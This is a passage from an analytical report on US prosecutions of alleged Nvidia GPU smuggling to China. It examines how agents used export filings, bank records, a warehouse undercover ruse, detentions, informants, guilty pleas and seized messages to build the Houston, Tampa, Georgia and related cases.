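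The department says that ALX falsely labelled the December 2024 shipment and that it contained GPUs that needed a licence for export to China. It does not explain how agents know this. They may have inspected the boxes or matched the shipment to something ALX had recently bought.

Even with these records, Geng and Yang could have argued that they believed a Chinese investor was paying for a Malaysian customer's servers. According to the department, phones that agents seized in the week before the charges became public held messages about sending controlled chips through Malaysia to evade the law. Those messages make that argument much harder.

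### How agents get bank records

Agents can search AES without asking anyone outside the government. For bank records, they generally need a subpoena, a legal demand for documents. Prosecutors can issue one on behalf of a grand jury without first showing a judge probable cause. The bank hands over account-opening forms, statements and details of wire transfers. Federal law gives individuals some privacy rights over their bank records, but these rights mostly do not extend to companies, which received most of the payments in these cases.

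A wire transfer record normally identifies the sender, the recipient and the banks that handled the payment. American banks must keep these records for five years, so agents who start late can still reconstruct a scheme. When a company in Shenzhen pays one in Houston, the recipient's bank in Houston has the sender's name. It usually does not know where the sender got the money, and American agents have little power to make a bank in Shenzhen tell them.

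Banks also send information to the government without a subpoena. They must file a suspicious activity report with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) if a transaction above a threshold, usually $5,000, appears to involve a crime or makes no sense for the customer. In November 2023, FinCEN and BIS asked banks to put a keyword in reports about suspected evasion of export controls so that investigators could find them easily.

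Agents normally use these reports only as leads. To prove a payment in court, an agent subpoenas the underlying bank records and cites those, so the report need not appear in an affidavit.

The alleged smugglers in the Houston case worried about this sort of evidence. After BIS detained their GPUs, they discussed which company to present as the seller. Fox quotes a planning document that one of them posted on 6 June 2025. One option in it was a firm in Singapore, with a warning that BIS might then retrieve the firm's records from SWIFT, the network that banks use to send each other payment instructions. The alternative was a second Colorado company, acknowledged in the document to be a shell that could not withstand close scrutiny. The document included a suggestion to build that company a simple website.

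An operating company's payment records might contradict the group's story, but a shell company would have no payments to show that it ever bought the goods. The document also listed contracts, purchase orders and invoices that the group still had to fill in for transactions that had supposedly already happened.

### When the payer is not the customer

In an ordinary sale, the company that wants the servers pays for them. If someone else pays, that payer may be the real buyer, and the declared customer may exist only on paper. The payment can also be innocent, as when a parent company pays for its subsidiary or a lender finances the purchase. An unexpected payer is a good reason to ask who will use the goods, but investigators need other evidence to find out.

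The EarthMade case shows how a smuggler could pass a simple version of this test. Greg Lui's company received more than $176 million from two Malaysian companies between January and October 2024, according to MyNewsLA's *San Gabriel Man Charged in $300M China Smuggling Case* (2026). The servers allegedly went to Malaysia and Singapore before China. Anyone who compared only the countries would see nothing strange about a payment from Malaysia for goods going to Malaysia. The payers' business was more suspicious. Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026) describes both as shipping companies, which would hardly need that many AI servers.

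In January 2024, Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million from an American manufacturer, and he and an associate arranged to ship them from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. That is about $281,000 per server, close to the $266,330 on the Georgia case's purchase order from a few weeks earlier.

The packing list for the 27 servers showed that they contained controlled GPUs. Lui had little reason to hide this, because exports to Malaysia needed no licence at the time and the alleged lie was about where the servers would end up. The Houston group could also have listed its GPUs accurately on its Canadian shipments, but perhaps its members feared that a customs officer would ask why H200s were going to a freight depot in Toronto. An accurate packing list is very useful to prosecutors because it is good evidence of what was in the boxes, and anyone who read it would have known that the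 servers could not go to China without a licence.

In March 2024, according to the indictment, one of Lui's alleged co-conspirators emailed a Malaysian government official to say that the 27 servers had gone on to a buyer in China. The published accounts do not explain why the co-conspirator would tell an official this, or when American investigators obtained the email. EarthMade's payments from Malaysia continued for another seven months. If the official warned the United States promptly, agents either could not stop the trade or chose to monitor it instead.

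The email is strong evidence about this one order, which is about 2.5 per cent of the $300 million in the case. The published accounts do not trace any other EarthMade shipment to a particular buyer, and the $176 million from Malaysia is only a little over half of the alleged total. Prosecutors may well have more evidence that they have not made public.

Some of the government's public claims go further than the documents it has described. In the Department of Justice announcement, Roman Rozhavsky of the FBI says that Lui allegedly sold the technology to "the Chinese government", but the email, as prosecutors describe it, mentions only a buyer based in China. IANS's *US man charged in $300 million China tech case* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse Lui of knowing that the real users were in China. Someone else's email would not prove that unless prosecutors can show he saw it or learned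 of its contents.

Prosecutors have also charged Lui with conspiracy to commit money laundering, which carries up to 20 years in prison. In American law, laundering includes hiding the profits of a crime. It also includes sending money into the country to promote certain crimes, including smuggling goods out of it, even if the money is clean. A payment from abroad for illegal exports can therefore be a crime in its own right, as well as evidence of smuggling. The published accounts do not make clear which kind of laundering prosecutors are alleging.

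In Tampa, the $3.9 million in wire transfers from China obviously did not match Janford Realtor's supposed property business. *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* (Gerut, 2025) describes a route from Alabama through Malaysia and Thailand to China. Brian Raymond, one of the alleged suppliers, lived in Huntsville, Alabama, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

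The $3.9 million is roughly the expected price of the 400 A100s that the group allegedly exported. Fox's valuation of the 85 A100s in the Houston case works out to $7,800 each, which would make 400 worth about $3.1 million. The transfers would probably not also have covered the ten H100 supercomputers and 50 H200s that law enforcement stopped, so either the buyers had not yet paid for all of those or the money came by another route. This calculation is rough because prices vary with a chip's age and condition.

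The sums in Hsu's case were much larger. The $50 million or more that reached Hao Global from China would have covered most of the $60 million in GPUs that Fox describes it buying. (This $50 million is separate from the goods and cash in the U.S. Department of Justice's *'Operation Gatekeeper' Disrupts Trafficking Network and Seizes More Than $50 Million*.)

Fortune Global's $1.5 million went directly to Hao Global, but other funds came indirectly, in some cases through front companies. Front companies slow payment tracing because investigators have to establish who controls them. In Hsu's case, agents also had shipping records showing that the GPUs travelled to China through Singapore and Malaysia, so they did not have to rely on payments alone to identify where the goods had gone.

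### Whether records have opened a case

No public account shows that an export filing or a bank record started any of these investigations. The El Monte investigation is the most likely to have started that way, because the department's summary lists the review of export and business records first. But agents could have done that review after the failed check on the customer in Singapore, or after a tip that the summary leaves out.

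ALX would have been fairly easy to spot for anyone screening AES for smugglers, because it was a new company that repeatedly sent graphics hardware to freight companies in two countries that smugglers commonly use as stopovers. It had made at least 20 such shipments before the one in December 2024, and the arrests came about eight months after that shipment. Perhaps nobody noticed the pattern for a long time, or somebody noticed it early but needed many months to show that the GPUs were going to China.

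Screening is hard because legitimate exporters also send plenty of cargo through forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia, which are centres of the electronics trade. A search for GPUs going to those forwarders would return many innocent companies along with ALX, and it would miss the New York shipments described as "adapters".

A bank might have recognized Janford Realtor's activity as suspicious more easily, without any knowledge of export law. It would probably have known that its customer claimed to sell property, and it could see millions of dollars arriving from China and large payments going to computer suppliers. The public record does not show whether a bank reported the account.

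Agents can search AES much more easily once they have learned from another source what to look for. After the warehouse visits in May 2025, they had a brand name, odd product descriptions and an address in Colorado, which they could use to look for shipments by companies they did not yet know about. Fox does not say whether they found any.

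## Detained shipments and undercover agents

Agents in the Houston case inferred from paperwork that three pallets of "adapters" held GPUs, but investigators have to open a box before it leaves the country to prove what is in it. The Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department inspect, search, detain and seize controlled goods and conduct undercover investigations. BIS combined these powers in New Jersey in May 2025, when the owners of about $30 million in detained hardware tried to buy it back from an undercover agent.

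### How a detention works

Agents can stop a pallet in an inland warehouse, before it reaches an airport, if they believe someone is about to export it illegally. At the border, CBP officers can usually open outgoing cargo without a warrant and can order a carrier to unload it.

A detention is a temporary hold, and the goods still belong to their owner. BIS notifies the owner or the shipper and asks for evidence that the export is lawful, such as an invoice, proof of payment, technical specifications and a statement of who will use the goods. BIS may then release the goods. If agents have probable cause to believe someone tried to export them illegally, the government can seize them and start forfeiture proceedings to take ownership. Anyone who wants them back normally has to file a claim under penalty of perjury.

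A smuggler whose shipment is detained can stay silent and lose the goods, or send BIS a false explanation, which is another crime.

Prosecutors lose little by stopping a shipment early, because the 2018 act punishes attempts and conspiracies as heavily as completed exports. But a detention may hurt the investigation, because owners who hear about it know the government has noticed them and can change their route or delete their messages.

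### The detention in Atlanta

Alan Hao Hsu got a similar warning in February 2025, when BIS agents detained 32 GPU baseboards he was trying to export through Atlanta. The shipment had "incorrect and misclassified shipping information", according to CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*, which draws on court documents.

This is the earliest known contact between the government and Hsu's network, so it could have triggered the whole Houston investigation. It came three months before the warehouse tip, and Fox says agents were already investigating the scheme when that tip arrived. The false paperwork explains what was wrong with the shipment, but none of the public accounts explains why the government singled it out. An officer may have picked it out from the export filings, somebody may have reported it, or agents may already have been following Hsu.

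The Wire China reports that after the detention he switched to a network of warehouses around New York, and on 14 March his company arranged to collect more GPUs from its American supplier. It is unclear whether BIS had told the supplier about the Atlanta detention. There is no sign that anyone was following the March load, though agents could have let the purchases continue to find out who else was involved. Fox relies on shipping records and a later interview to describe where the load went.

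### The warehouse in Secaucus

On 10 May 2025, agents interviewed a representative of the logistics company that leased the warehouse in Secaucus, New Jersey. Fox gives the same date for the tip about the pallets, so the representative was probably its source. He does not say whether the representative or the agents called first.

The logistics company received, stored and repacked freight for a customer in China. Whenever a shipment arrived, the customer sent "engineers" to test and inspect it. The representative had watched them at least once and seen that everything was marked "Nvidia". Agents received photographs the representative had taken, which showed engineers working on at least four pallets of what looked like GPU baseboards. After each inspection, a truck took the goods to the same shipping company in New York.

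The warehouse held 14 pallets that day, and another 26 were on the way. Two engineers were due on 12 May for the next inspection, which gave agents two days to prepare.

An undercover agent who spoke Mandarin spent about an hour in the warehouse on 12 May. He watched two men open boxes of baseboards and cover Nvidia's product codes with "SANDKYAN" labels from preprinted sheets, which also had new barcodes. One of the men told him that they had to cover all the original labels for "export purposes". O'Neill, the BIS agent who swore the affidavit against Fanyue Gong, adds that the undercover agent said he had thought the men were there to check that the products worked. The man replied that the products had no problems. When the agent asked about the export problems, the man said they shouldn't discuss them.

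The relabeller had now told a federal agent that he was not there to test the electronics. That ruled out the most obvious innocent explanation, since testing expensive electronics before shipping is normal and a company might well send engineers to do it. He had also connected the labels with exporting, though he did not name China.

The undercover agent returned on 13 May with a BIS colleague. The pallets from the previous day all had SANDKYAN labels, and somebody had put new tape over the anti-tampering tape on the boxes. Labels on the outside described the contents as "Adapter Group", made in Taiwan. The newly delivered pallets included servers with A100 baseboards. Agents found only three documents showing where any of the goods had come from. Two were bills of lading among the discarded packaging, which named a Massachusetts retailer as the seller. The third was an invoice on one pallet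 for 100 H200s, supposedly sold to a company in Australia.

Agents then removed all the GPUs instead of letting the pallets go on to New York and following them. Following them might have exposed more of the route, but the earlier "adapters" had gone from New York to Canada, and agents would have risked about $30 million worth of hardware to learn something they could partly get from shipping records.

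### The supposed theft

Gong apparently did not know that the GPUs were gone. According to O'Neill, Gong told the relabellers at 10:44 that night to "continue tomorrow". Three days later, the man who had spoken to the undercover agent was added to a group chat for the client. Its members asked him to show them the warehouse on video. They also asked whether there was surveillance footage and what number plates the trucks had.

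The people expecting the goods in New York decided that the undercover agent had stolen them. Fox does not explain how they reached this conclusion, but the agent had been in the warehouse on two consecutive days. Neither affidavit suggests that agents had planned for this. They had removed the goods without telling the owners, and when the owners wrongly blamed the undercover agent, the agents went along with it.

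Strangers began calling the government-controlled warehouse where BIS was keeping the goods. A lawyer for the second Colorado-registered company also wrote to the owner of the Secaucus warehouse, claiming that the goods belonged to his client. The group later admitted among themselves that this company was a shell.

On 20 May the logistics representative gave the undercover agent contact details for a Mandarin speaker apparently based in China. When the agent asked about the lawyer's letter, the man said he had requested it and would tell the lawyer to stand down. He then offered money for the goods, and they agreed on $1 million, about three per cent of the hardware's value. An American company would pay the money into a Houston bank account that the government had set up. The man asked the agent to write a fictitious invoice so that the company could justify the payment.

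His one condition was that his side inspect the goods before paying. On 23 May he sent the names of six inspectors.

Benlin Yuan had supplied those names, according to Fox. Yuan ran a Virginia data centre services firm, which The Wire China identifies as Asiacom Americas. On 21 May a senior employee of its Chinese parent invited him to a group chat about getting the goods back. The group included people from Fortune Global, the Hong Kong logistics firm that had wired money to Hsu. They sent Yuan an inventory, discussed trucks and asked whether his side could write a cheque. When he heard the amount was $1 million, he replied that it was large and difficult.

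The six men came on 27 May. Undercover agents watched them open every box and check the contents against packets of instructions in English and Mandarin. The packets had photographs of Nvidia's labels and of boards with SANDKYAN labels. Afterwards, the man in China sent the agent screenshots of the $1 million transfer. The agent confirmed the money had arrived, then said it was too late in the day to load the cargo.

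Three semi-trailer trucks and BIS agents arrived the next morning. The agents announced that they were detaining everything and moved it to a government storage facility. Fox uses "detained" for both 13 May and 28 May, but the government held the goods throughout that period and did not let the owners know until 28 May.

### What the ruse produced

The people who had ordered the labelling came forward to claim the GPUs because they thought they were dealing with a thief. If agents had announced the detention on 13 May, those people could have accepted the loss and stayed silent, leaving agents with only the GPUs, the labels and the two men applying them.

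The owners' response is also evidence of what they knew. A lawful owner of $30 million worth of stolen computers would normally call the police, but they called off their lawyer, offered to pay the supposed thief and asked him for a false invoice. When someone in the group chat asked Yuan on 23 May to make sure that the inspectors did not mention China or who had sent them, he replied, "Alright."

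Yuan's alleged role depends heavily on the ruse. Fox says Yuan entered the conspiracy on 21 May, the day he joined the chat, and if agents had detained the goods openly, he would have had no inspection to organise. His lawyers could argue that the government created the occasion for the crime, but an entrapment defence generally requires the government to have induced someone who was not otherwise ready to commit the offence, and Yuan's own business associates approached him.

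He may have a better argument about how much he understood. On 28 May, after the detention, he asked what Fortune Global had to do with the goods and said the group needed to work out a response "based on the facts". It would be odd to write this if he already knew everything about the shipment, but his agreement to keep quiet about China is harder to explain. The Wire China reports that Yuan and Gong have both pleaded not guilty.

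The inspectors' packets gave agents the owners' own list of the goods, which was more practical. BIS's inventory is worded differently, but its numbers match the owners' list if the entries are paired as follows.

| Inspectors' list | BIS inventory |
|---|---|
| 91 H200 baseboards | 91 H200 baseboards |
| 43 A100 modules | 20 A100 baseboards, plus 23 Nvidia baseboards that agents could not identify because of the altered labels |
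| 2 whole servers and 29 motherboards | 31 Supermicro servers, of which at least 25 had A100 baseboards |
| 14 cards | 14 boxes of H200s, ten to a box |

This pairing is an inference that Fox does not make himself. If it is right, the 23 boards that agents could not identify were A100s, according to the owners' list. It would also mean that the relabelling fooled agents who had the boards in front of them, but failed because the owners needed an accurate list for themselves. BIS valued everything at about $30.3 million. The H200 baseboards alone would have held 728 GPUs.

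The ruse also gave investigators time. On 28 May, within minutes of hearing that the Commerce Department had the goods, a member of the group chat told the others to dissolve it and "Delete everyone." Openly detaining the goods on 13 May might have caused the same panic two weeks earlier. During those two weeks, agents visited the New York shipping company, and by the end one of Yuan's employees was giving them information.

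The logistics representative bore some of the risk, though Fox mentions no threats. The owners knew that the goods had disappeared from the company's warehouse, and for at least a week they believed a criminal had them.

### The response to the notice

BIS sent its detention notice on 3 June to the second Colorado company's lawyer, whose law firm was based in China. He had waited outside the warehouse on 27 and 28 May and given an agent his card.

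Judging by a voice message that Yuan recorded four days later, BIS wanted the invoice and proof of payment. This was a problem for the group because the real buyer was a Hong Kong company that had no licence. Yuan and two senior employees of the Chinese parent met online on 4 June, and the next day one of them circulated several possible chains of ownership. In one, a Singapore company bought the equipment from an American supplier and sold it to the Colorado company, which leased it to Asiacom Americas. This version presumably appealed to the group because GPUs for use in Virginia would not have needed an export licence.

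Another member of the group drafted matching end-use statements that the H200s would be spare stock for maintenance within the United States and that the servers would run simulations for research into "electric vehicles/education/healthcare/social media".

According to a planning document from 6 June, they had no way to explain 29 motherboards and 100 H200 cards, the latter "belonging to another owner". The invoice that agents had found in Secaucus was also for 100 H200s, so these may have been the cards supposedly going to Australia, although BIS counted 140. Either way, more than one owner seems to have been sending goods through the warehouse.

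The document also included a false timeline, in which the logistics representative moved the goods to a second warehouse on 15 May and BIS detained them on 28 May. Agents had taken the goods on 13 May, and the agency for which the document was being prepared knew where they had been. The people preparing it may still have believed the goods had been stolen, or they may have wanted to leave the theft out.

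In his voice message, Yuan said that if Asiacom Americas became the customer, the dates on some of the documents would be wrong, and he asked of the manipulation, "wouldn't it be quite obvious?" Fox presents this as proof that Yuan knew his company was not the real customer. That reading seems right, but a jury could also take the message as a warning to the others to stop. Fox does not report that the group ever sent BIS the story.

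### The 85 A100s

The loss of the Secaucus goods may also have pushed another shipment towards the investigators. On 17 May, four days after the removal, a senior employee of the Chinese parent told Yuan he was helping a friend who needed a warehouse at short notice. He did not want a large public one. Yuan offered his own office in Sterling, Virginia, and asked how long he would be storing "GPU Servers".

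On 28 May the employee cooperating with agents told them there were Nvidia GPUs in the office and sent photographs of the boxes. Agents did not detain the GPUs. Over the next few days the employee removed Nvidia's labels, as one of the alleged conspirators had asked, and gave them to the agents. Yuan did not want him to apply the false labels, apparently because Yuan thought they would look suspicious.

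A truck collected the GPUs on 2 June. The employee sent agents the bill of lading, which named Yuan's company as the shipper, and the agents tracked the load to a warehouse in New Jersey. They visited the next day on what Fox calls "an industry outreach", a term BIS normally uses for visits to explain the rules to companies, so the warehouse staff may have thought it was routine. The staff said they handled only imports from China and that their headquarters had asked them to store this pallet for a customer. The pallet now had labels describing the contents as "Contactor controllers" made in Taiwan, and a packing slip for Germany.

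The visit probably alarmed the owners. By 6 June the shipment had a new freight forwarder and was booked to leave Newark on 8 June for San Francisco and then Taipei. On 6 June BIS told the forwarder that it was detaining the goods. The next day an employee of the Chinese parent told Yuan in a voice message to forget about the merchandise because it was "too risky".

Agents opened all 26 boxes on 10 June and found the 85 A100s, worth about $663,000. The forwarder did not have the documents that BIS requested from it, so one of the alleged conspirators tried to help by sending it a "PCIE Module Catalogue", still using the vague product description from the new paperwork.

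By waiting, agents learned who collected the GPUs, where the false labels were attached and how quickly the owners could replace a German customer with a Taiwanese one. Waiting also let the shipment progress from storage in an office to an attempted export, which is much easier to charge. This was less risky than it would have been in Secaucus, because the chips were worth about a fiftieth as much and an informant was reporting on them.

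Because the GPUs were stopped in Newark, nobody can show where they would have gone after Taipei, and exports to Taiwan needed no licence. Prosecutors have to use the false papers, the changes of route and the shipment's links to Fortune Global to prove that the GPUs were bound for China. Those links are fairly strong, since the packing list had the same Colorado address as the "adapters".

When the Department of Justice announced the Houston case, it reported seizing more than $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash. Publicly described shipments and payments account for roughly $38 million of that: $30.3 million from Secaucus, $663,000 from Newark, the $1 million payment, and perhaps $6 million for the boards in Atlanta, at the price Hsu had agreed with Lenovo. The rest could be undisclosed shipments or money from bank accounts.

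### The Tampa shipments

In the Tampa case, law enforcement stopped two of the four exports. One contained ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s, and the other contained 50 H200s. The Department of Justice says law enforcement "disrupted" these exports but does not explain how or when.

Prosecutors are seeking forfeiture of the 50 H200s, which suggests that agents had physically stopped them, perhaps at a port or a freight company. The announcement does not mention forfeiture of the supercomputers, possibly because the conspirators never received them. For example, agents may have warned the supplier, or the manufacturer may have cancelled the order. The word "disrupted" could describe either a failed order or a detained shipment. Axelbank reports in *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*, a local television report, that the authorities recovered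 some of the parts, which is consistent with either explanation.

Greg Kehoe, the US attorney in Tampa, asked Axelbank what a property company, Janford Realtor, was doing sending GPUs to Malaysia and Thailand, and called it "a round peg in a square hole". He was speaking after the indictment, when the mismatch was easy to see, and he did not say that the company's name had led a customs officer to inspect a shipment. The company had already completed two exports under that name, totalling 400 A100s.

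Hon Ning Ho, one of its owners, allegedly tried to change the name in May to "Janford AI Solutions Realty". Public accounts contain no explanation for the change. He may have thought the old name attracted attention, or someone may have asked him about it. If a bank or freight company had asked, that would help show how the case began.

Ho faces four counts of violating the Export Control Reform Act, matching the total number of completed and stopped exports. The stopped shipments may have led investigators to the completed ones. After finding the 50 H200s, agents would have had good reason to examine the company's other exports, and could have discovered the 400 A100s that way. But they could equally have found the completed exports first and been waiting for the next one.

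### Undercover purchases

No affidavit or official announcement in the six American cases is known to describe an "undercover buy", in which an agent poses as a customer and buys the illegal goods, though press reports on AI chip cases sometimes use the term. In Houston, the alleged smugglers instead paid the undercover agent for hardware they already considered theirs.

The undercover buys used in drug cases are harder to use for GPUs because, unlike with heroin, one American can lawfully sell an H100 to another. An agent posing as a customer in New Jersey would have no evidence of a crime unless the seller also agreed to send the chips to China. The agent would have to pose as a Chinese buyer, or as a middleman working for one, and persuade a supplier to arrange an export. Agents would then have to stop the shipment or lose sight of it abroad.

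It would also be expensive at the prices Hsu paid. The government could recover the money if the operation succeeded, but an agency might hesitate to pay for a convincing order. The Secaucus operation cost much less. Agents needed a warehouse, a bank account and someone who could negotiate in Mandarin, and they received $1 million from the people they were investigating.

An agent could also pose as a corrupt seller and offer chips to people who want to smuggle them. This would avoid the cost of buying, but defendants would be more likely to claim entrapment because the government would have offered them the opportunity. In Secaucus, the relabelling was already under way when the undercover agent first arrived, so his targets cannot easily blame him for the export plan.

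### Routine inspections

None of these cases is publicly known to have started with a random customs inspection of a shipment. Agents went to the Secaucus warehouse because of the tip, and they had followed the 85 A100s from Virginia to Newark. The Georgia case involved a border search, but of a traveller's belongings. According to CRN, officers stopped Matthew Kelly at Newark airport on 13 February 2026 as he arrived from Rome, and detained his laptop and phone. BIS had known about the alleged scheme for two years by then, so the search was probably not random.

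The Atlanta case is the best candidate for one that began with a routine inspection. An inspection can reveal misclassified goods, and nothing published so far points to an earlier lead. But according to the accounts, BIS agents stopped the shipment, and CBP carries out most routine cargo checks. CBP could have found the boards and called BIS, which often happens, or BIS could have asked in advance for the shipment to be held. A copy of the hold request, with its date and the agency that made it, would probably show which happened.

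Random inspections are unlikely to find smuggled chips. The 85 A100s fitted on a single pallet, and an officer who opened the boxes would also have to recognise the contents. The boards in Secaucus had false brand names and part numbers, and agents who already knew about the scheme could not identify 23 of them.

Inspection helps even less when the goods match the paperwork, as they allegedly did in Greg Lui's shipment of 27 servers to Kuala Lumpur. Without other information, a customs officer who opened every crate would have had little reason to hold the shipment.

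## Informants, guilty pleas and seized messages

Agents can find out what is in a crate by opening it and where it went from shipping papers. To convict someone under the 2018 act, prosecutors also have to prove what that person knew. Much of that evidence comes from people inside the schemes and from messages on their phones.

### The employee in Virginia

In the Houston case, agents approached an employee of Asiacom Americas, the Virginia company that Benlin Yuan ran, and he agreed to give them information. Fox does not date the approach, but it was probably in the last week of May 2025. On 23 May, an executive of the Chinese parent company told Yuan that this employee would soon organise colleagues to inspect the Secaucus goods. The undercover agent received the six inspectors' names the same day, and investigators worked out that at least four of them worked for Asiacom, which gave them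 a short list of people who might talk. The employee's earliest dated report came on 28 May, when he told agents about the GPUs in the company's office.

The employee was valuable because the alleged conspirators gave him jobs to do. On 29 May, a man who apparently worked for the Shenzhen technology company sent him written instructions to open the boxes in the office, cut the Nvidia labels off 85 smaller packages and stick a shipping mark on each outer box. On 2 June, the employee opened an unexpected parcel from Hong Kong and found hundreds of SANDKYAN labels, identical to the ones in Secaucus. The parcel linked the two sets of chips. Without it, Yuan's lawyers could more easily have argued that Yuan was only lending storage space to a friend of his boss.

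Agents could check parts of the employee's account. The pallet they found in New Jersey on 3 June carried the same "Contactor controllers" labels that the man in Shenzhen had sent the employee. Purchase records also showed that a Singapore company had bought the GPUs from a Massachusetts retailer and shipped them under the second Colorado company's name, but with Asiacom's address.

Fox discloses in a footnote that the employee is in the United States lawfully, has no criminal record and is applying for permanent residence. He says the employee is not helping for money or "judicial consideration", which presumably means leniency in court. But the federal government will decide the residence application, so the employee has a reason to please federal agents even if nobody promised him anything. Prosecutors would have to tell the defence about the application before a trial anyway.

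His evidence is weakest where he interprets what other people meant. On 29 May he asked an executive of the parent company whether to reply in the group chat to the man in Shenzhen. The executive answered that "Manager Yuan does not want that done" because there could be problems. The employee told agents he took this to mean that the Nvidia labels could come off but Yuan did not want the false ones put on. He may be right, since the executive had just advised him to say he was waiting for his boss's instructions about the labels. But he had asked about replying in the chat, and the answer also makes sense as a response to that question.

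Fox writes in his summary that Yuan "directed" the employee not to attach the false labels, but a jury would hear the employee's interpretation of what an executive said Yuan wanted. Prosecutors have firmer evidence on the same point because the executive also posted the full labelling instructions in a chat that included Yuan.

### The relabeller

On 29 May 2025, agents in New York arrested the Secaucus relabeller who had told the undercover agent that the new labels were for "export purposes". The charge was improper entry, for crossing from Mexico near McAllen, Texas. It allowed prosecutors to hold him quickly because they needed to show only how he had entered the country, not what he knew about export law. He made a statement after agents read him his rights, and they interviewed him again on 25 July with his lawyer present.

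He said Fanyue Gong had hired him for four or five relabelling jobs in New Jersey, according to O'Neill. Gong paid him in cash or by cheque and let him use Gong's car to get there. He got the warehouse addresses from a group chat of 20 to 30 people, some with Chinese phone numbers. A man who had since gone back to China trained him before his first job. The labels were always at the warehouse when he arrived, and he did not know where the boxes went after he left.

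Messages in the chat, whose name translates as "stick labels in warehouses", support much of this. On 9 May, a user called "4.32" wrote that new labels had arrived and the workers should ask the warehouse for the delivery. On 11 May, Gong told the relabeller to meet at Eighth Avenue the next day and go to the Secaucus address, where the undercover agent found him.

The relabeller had obvious reasons to blame Gong. He had covered the labels himself, so prosecutors could have charged him over the chips as well as his entry into the country. O'Neill does not say whether prosecutors offered the relabeller anything or what became of the immigration charge. Fox's footnote gives readers more information for judging the Asiacom employee.

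He did hurt himself by admitting that he suspected the relabelling "was not a good thing", though he said Gong never told him what it was for. He had watched videos on Chinese platforms explaining that such Nvidia products could not be exported to China. His remark to the undercover agent, made before he had any reason to bargain, also shows that he connected the labels with exports.

This is evidence of what the relabeller knew, but Gong's knowledge is a separate question. The messages that O'Neill quotes from Gong are about times, addresses and quantities, and none mentions China or exports. A jury might still reason that if a hired labourer had learned about the rules from social media, the owner of a technology company must have known them too.

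The gap may explain the difference in charges. Gong faces up to 10 years in prison for conspiracy to smuggle goods, while Yuan faces up to 20 for conspiracy to violate the Export Control Reform Act, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The smuggling law covers helping to conceal goods while knowing that others mean to export them illegally, so it fits the allegation that Gong organised the labelling and left the shipping to others. Prosecutors still have to prove that he knew the export would be illegal.

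### Hsu's plea

Alan Hao Hsu pleaded guilty in October 2025, so prosecutors no longer had to argue that he knew where Lenovo's GPUs were going. Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025) lists the steps he took to hide their destination, including writing false end-user certificates and giving vacant office suites in Sugar Land as business addresses.

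He faced a maximum of 10 years in prison, half the maximum under the 2018 act. His company could be fined up to twice its gross gain. He also stayed free on bond while Yuan and Gong were in custody. Cooperation could explain that, but so could his ties to Texas.

The case against Yuan and Gong shows no clear sign of Hsu's help. Fox and O'Neill swore their affidavits at least seven weeks after his plea, and both describe his purchases in almost the same words, calling him "Houston Resident-1". Neither cites anything he said, relying instead on shipping records, bank transfers and the logistics representative. Hsu may never have dealt with Yuan or Gong, since the affidavits link him to them only through Fortune Global, the Hong Kong logistics firm. Agents may also have left out his statements because his plea was still secret.

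If he does testify, he would be most useful on Fortune Global, because he could explain who there asked for the chips and what they told him to say to Lenovo. The court was due to sentence him in February 2026, so one of the judgments EconoTimes mentions without naming the defendant could be his.

### Sun's plea and the missing Tampa papers

Willy Sun's cooperation may matter more, because Wally Liaw, a prominent defendant in the Supermicro case, is fighting the charges. Liaw's lawyers can accept that servers reached China and still argue that he thought the buyer in Southeast Asia was keeping them. Sun, the broker, prepared dummy servers for an inspection. He can describe who instructed him and whether they mentioned China.

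Under his reported plea terms, Sun must testify if prosecutors ask, and he is scheduled to be sentenced four months after Liaw's next court date. Courts often wait to sentence a cooperating defendant until he has testified, so that the judge can take his help into account. The delay also keeps pressure on him to satisfy the prosecutors. That pressure is the main reason to treat such testimony cautiously, as judges usually warn juries to do.

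Sun pleaded guilty exactly two months before the court unsealed the charges against Shuwei Shao. According to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026), Shao was an executive who allegedly worked on the Singapore company's behalf. Sun could have identified Shao, but the government had been investigating for over a year and could also have learned about him from company records or inspections abroad.

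No plea agreement or cooperating defendant is publicly known in the Tampa case, though some of the pleas that EconoTimes counts may come from it. FOX 13's *Weeks after Tampa indictments over AI chip smuggling, Trump authorizes exports* reported only that the prosecutions would continue. Brian Raymond, the alleged supplier, would be an obvious person for prosecutors to approach because he could say what the buyers told him about their customers.

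### What the messages add

In the Georgia case, prosecutors quote a message that reads, in capitals, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA". The writer evidently expected the truth to cause trouble with the deal. On its own, the message could have an innocent explanation, since a businessman might keep quiet about a Chinese partner because he thinks the seller will overreact, even if the goods really are going to Thailand. That explanation is much harder to believe given Tommy Shad English's signed certificate that the servers were not going to China.

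The Houston group similarly told Yuan to keep the inspectors from revealing "where the merchandise is going" or mentioning "[our] end in China", and he answered, "Alright."

The original messages are in Mandarin. Fox calls his versions "certified translations", while O'Neill calls his "translations". Certification normally means that a translator has vouched for the accuracy of the text, but it cannot remove an ambiguity in the original. The square brackets around "our" show that the word was added. Asiacom had a Chinese parent, so the "end in China" could refer to the people who had arranged the inspection rather than the buyer of the chips. The instruction about where the merchandise was going is therefore more damaging. Yuan's one-word answer is also not a full confession, since people often reply that way to show that they have read a message.

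After BIS detained the goods, the messages became more explicit. The planning document of 6 June, in which the group compared false histories of the purchase, also listed questions for an American lawyer, including whether "the path of transaction we designed" would violate the Export Administration Regulations, the rules that BIS enforces. The wording suggests that the group was inventing the purchase a month after it had supposedly taken place.

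Yuan's lawyers could use the same passage, because someone who plans to ask a lawyer whether something is legal may be trying to obey the law. On 28 May, Yuan had also asked for a response "based on the facts". The lawyers might also claim that the questions are privileged, meaning that they are confidential requests for legal advice that the government cannot use. Privilege does not protect advice sought to commit a fraud, so a judge would have to decide why the group wanted a lawyer.

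Others in the chats were less concerned with accuracy. One said he had told his "proxy" to claim to know nothing if police asked where the cargo was going. In the labelling chat, "4.32" said two new labels were needed "to cover these two parts: the barcode and NVIDIA trademark". On 8 May the same user posted the text of a label that gave China as the country of origin. Five days later, agents found boxes marked "Made in Taiwan", so the group seems to have chosen which origin to declare.

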